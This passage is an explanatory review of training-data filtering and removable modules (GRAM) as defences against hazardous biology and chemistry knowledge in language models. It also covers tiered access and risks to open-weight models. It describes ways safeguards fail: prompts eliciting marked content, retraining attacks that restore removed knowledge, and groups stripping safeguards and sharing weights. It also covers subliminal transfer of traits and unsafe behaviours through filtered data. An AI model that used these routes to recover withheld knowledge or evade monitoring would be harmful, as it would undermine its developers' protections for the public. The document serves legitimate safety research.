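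The tests may also understate how much useful knowledge the filter removes. To check that useful biology had survived, O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with WMDP. That choice makes sense if the aim is to separate useful biology from the material WMDP covers, but it means the results leave out any loss to virologists, even though most of the documents the filter removed in midtraining were scientific papers, commonly on biomedicine, public health and virology.

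*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge in these fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so neither keywords nor cruder forms of unlearning can separate them. It proposes leaving hazardous sentences in the training data, putting a special marker before each one, and building later safeguards that use the markers. This would preserve the knowledge for legitimate science, but it would lose the main advantage of filtering because, as Chen and colleagues point out about similar methods, a model trained on marked text still learns its content, and a clever prompt might bring it out.

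## Looking up or inferring what was filtered out

A model that can search the web can look up facts that were filtered out of its training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use such facts when someone put the right passage in the prompt. A model that reasons well may be able to infer the missing facts without looking them up, if the remaining training data contain enough clues.

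### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is unusually attractive because, if a model contains no information about a dangerous subject, an attacker gains little by tricking it into answering, or even by stealing it.

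But when Anthropic removed only the information directly related to weapons, the effect on what models could do was fairly small. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss.

Wei expected tools to make the problem worse, because models increasingly do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Even a perfect filter on training data doesn't limit what a model can read on the web while it works.

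Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that check requests and answers, and it can update these classifiers when a new kind of attack appears. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers on how developers keep AI systems under control, where users would lose less.

Wei gave no figures, so the account is hard to compare with the company's own 2025 experiment, in which Chen and colleagues reduced knowledge of weapons without a significant loss elsewhere. The two could both be right, because the experiment measured answers to multiple-choice questions, while Wei was asking whether a model with tools could still help someone build a weapon.

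### A reply from the *Deep Ignorance* team

One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions. Wei had not explained how thorough the filter was, how much harmless knowledge the models lost, or whether the tests resembled textbook questions or an expert's real work. Wei also had not made clear whether Anthropic had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

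The researcher also asked what Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with. In the *Deep Ignorance* project, adding general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did not do something similar, it could have avoided part of the loss Wei described.

The reply also proposed making two versions of a filtered model. More than 99% of users would get the general version, which might cover biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train a second copy on the removed documents and offer it only to registered users, such as biologists. The plan makes sense if advanced knowledge benefits a fairly small group of scientists and the danger comes mainly from the general public. It would not stop a dishonest biologist or keep the general model from reading papers.

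### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model can work out a fact that none of its training documents states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and "City 50337", a code name for Paris. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from Paris, so each document alone revealed little about which city it was.

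If we know how far the hidden city is from one known city, it must lie on a circle around that known city. The distance from a second known city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance usually shows which point is right. The documents together therefore identified the hidden city, although no single document did.

The researchers trained ten copies of the model, each on about 25,000 statements covering five hidden cities. When asked which city a label stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked about local food, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%. The models wrote out no reasoning, and the prompt contained none of the distances.

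In another test, each model saw the flips of a coin one at a time in training. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The researchers could identify the right coin from the probabilities the models later gave for each bias in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

These abilities were unreliable. The models did poorly on more complicated arithmetic functions and on data that mixed two functions without naming either. The training sets consisted almost entirely of clues, usually with a consistent label, whereas clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where it mattered for safety.

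That judgement is now more than two years old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both, and current models are far stronger than either. *From Small to Large* (2026) provides some newer evidence from models that had to reconstruct medical exam questions from the answer choices alone. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded 26.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, compared with 9.3% for the weakest model. However, the models might have seen these questions in training, and the test cannot distinguish memory from inference. Repeating it on a model whose developers had filtered the questions out of the training data would help to separate the two.

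Current models can also reason in writing for a long time, which Treutlein's team did not allow. How much this helps depends on the subject. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a strong enough mathematician could still prove it if every copy of the proof were removed. Finding the best drug among a thousand similar compounds may require details that only an experiment can reveal. If the remaining text makes every compound equally likely to be the best, reasoning cannot identify the best one, just as it could not confirm Einstein's theory from a few frames of a falling apple. In practice, research on related compounds would probably narrow the choice.

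### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter usually judges a document by what it contains. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. When van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, they followed these steps:

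1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as the panda.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, producing 30,000 answers.
3. A filter rejected anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They trained a "student", which began as a copy of the same model, on those lists.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

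A control student was trained on lists from a teacher with no favourite. The experiment confirmed the original finding, although the effect varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them. The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. The Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after learning from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control.

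The lists looked ordinary, and a simple statistical classifier was barely better than guessing at distinguishing the panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists (AUC 0.53). The student evidently picked up something in the numbers that this classifier missed.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Learning to imitate a teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and models with similar parameters may share behaviour that the training text never expresses. This would fit Cloud's experiments, described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), in which the trait passed only between models that shared a base or behaved very similarly. A shared base does not guarantee the effect, though. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B.

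Restricting the output did not reliably help. The same researchers expected one-digit numbers to carry less of the trait than three-digit numbers, but the one-digit numbers carried more. In *A balloon effect* (2026), banning the words or symbols through which a trait showed did not remove it. Intervening in the teacher's internal workings as it wrote the numbers worked better, halving how much of the trait reached the student.

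Stricter checks on meaning may also fail. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference can pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even ones that express the opposite preference. The study of AI agents found that unsafe behaviour could spread through filtered data, including in models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

These experiments concern preferences and habits. They do not show a model learning a laboratory procedure from lists of numbers, so they are weak evidence against filtering out dangerous knowledge. The results are a more serious problem for a developer who filters data to shape a model's behaviour and then trains it on text written by another model. Using text from a model in an unrelated family should reduce the risk.

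### Removable modules

Splitting a model into a general version and a specialist version works for one sensitive subject. With four subjects, a developer who wanted every combination would need 2⁴ = 16 models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) that provides all 16 from one training run. AE Studio developed GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic.

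For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general parameters and the virology module to make predictions. Training on this text always updates the module but updates the general parameters only part of the time, so most of what is specific to virology should end up in the module. On general text, training sometimes switches on a module at random, so the model learns to work with or without it.

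The output of a layer is then

general part + m₁ × (virology part) + m₂ × (cybersecurity part) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. A developer can delete a module from the version that most people use and keep it for a vetted laboratory.

The researchers measured performance by how much training an ordinary model needs to predict a kind of text equally well. A score of 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary one did after 60% of its training. They began with a tiny model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules.

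| Type of story | Separately filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics left in | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Stories about deadlines, taken out | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The last row shows how much of the score comes from general language ability. The filtered models had never trained on stories about deadlines, but they predicted them as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through its training.

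The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers. The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and had little effect on performance on general text. Switching on all four modules did not make the model worse at virology, although it had never trained on labelled data with all four on.

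The removal also withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, while retraining undid most of the effect of an unlearning method. But the retraining was a mild attack, with about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers expect a larger attack to restore part of the knowledge.

GRAM's advantage over filtering was clearest when half of the training data had no labels. GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where lower is better. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through as if they were general text. GRAM switches on every module for unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb most of what the model learns from those papers. This could reduce the harm done by labelling errors, which made word filtering much less effective. However, the team removed labels at random, while a real classifier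 is more likely to miss the documents that are hardest to recognise.

### Larger models and entangled knowledge

Roland's team repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, deleting the virology module left them further behind an ordinary model of the same size. Retraining also restored less in the larger models, partly because they had originally trained on more data while the amount of retraining data stayed the same. The team ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

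These comparisons are relative. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A developer deciding whether a model could help someone cause harm needs to know what it can do, not how far it trails another model. The tests measured only how well models predicted text and did not include the post-training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

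Entangled knowledge is a more basic problem, because a module can separate virology from other subjects but cannot separate the beneficial uses of virology from the harmful ones. Even the separation from other subjects is incomplete, since the general parameters can retain whatever virology shares with ordinary medicine. GRAM therefore does not remove Wei's objection that an effective filter would have to be very broad. It could reduce the drawbacks of a broad filter, because vetted scientists would keep the knowledge that everyone else lost.

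### Whether ignorance still helps a monitored model

Someone discussing Wei's account online extended the objection about tools, arguing that even a perfectly filtered model could look up dangerous material, so its developer would have to train it not to or monitor its work. On this view, if either method worked well enough, the filter would be unnecessary.

A participant in a separate discussion, about the work of Roland and colleagues, gave an answer that applies to both GRAM and filtering. A model that lacks virology knowledge has to read a lot of virology material before it can help with a dangerous task, which takes extra computing power. A developer that runs the model can also watch for that material and intervene before the model answers.

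Suppose one monitor misses 5% of dangerous answers, and another misses 20% of attempts to collect the material those answers draw on. If the two fail independently, 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% of attacks get past both, but the second monitor adds little if the same disguise works against each. So a filter cannot replace monitoring in a model with tools, but it can give an imperfect monitor another chance to catch an attack.

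### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic already gives different users different capabilities without removing knowledge from the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it launched in June 2026, were the same underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable automatically passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos, which it offered to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

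Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September the vetted partners for Mythos 5.1 also included some in the life sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which Fable is generally available with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

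The table compares this practice with the two proposals for restricting what the model knows.

| Approach | What the public version contains | What it takes to offer another version |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model with a specialist copy | Little of the sensitive subject | Further training and another model to run |
| GRAM | Little of the subject once its module is gone | Switching on a module |
| Fable and Mythos | The same knowledge as the specialist version | Changing the safeguards and vetting users |

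Anthropic can adjust its safeguards after release without retraining the model. The inconvenience to users is also visible. Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. But an attacker who gets past the safeguards can access everything the model knows. With GRAM or a filtered model, the attacker would still have to supply the missing knowledge.

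### When anyone can download the model

Monitoring and account checks work only while the developer runs the model, and a developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Wei compared filtering to classifiers that Anthropic controls. Without filtering, an open-weight model may have no lasting protection, which makes even a partial filter more attractive.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, produced the framework jointly. It recommends using filtering alongside other measures, partly because researchers do not yet know which training content produces which abilities. It describes separate modules as a newer idea, demonstrated only on small models.

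*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* adds that the results of filtering have varied. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective, and developers often do not publish enough detail to explain such differences. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, so a model that knows little biology might also be bad at searching for it. As of March 2026, the paper's authors knew of no direct test of this in large models.

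A filter that stops a novice working alone may still fail if a more skilled group shares a way around it. Tse and colleagues warn that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to use. A group could likewise train the missing knowledge back into a model and share the new weights.

Both papers therefore favour considering a gradual release. The framework cites Z.AI's own GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before the company gave wider access through its servers. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A developer can use the early stages to find out what a filtered model can look up or infer, while there is still time to change the model or withhold it.
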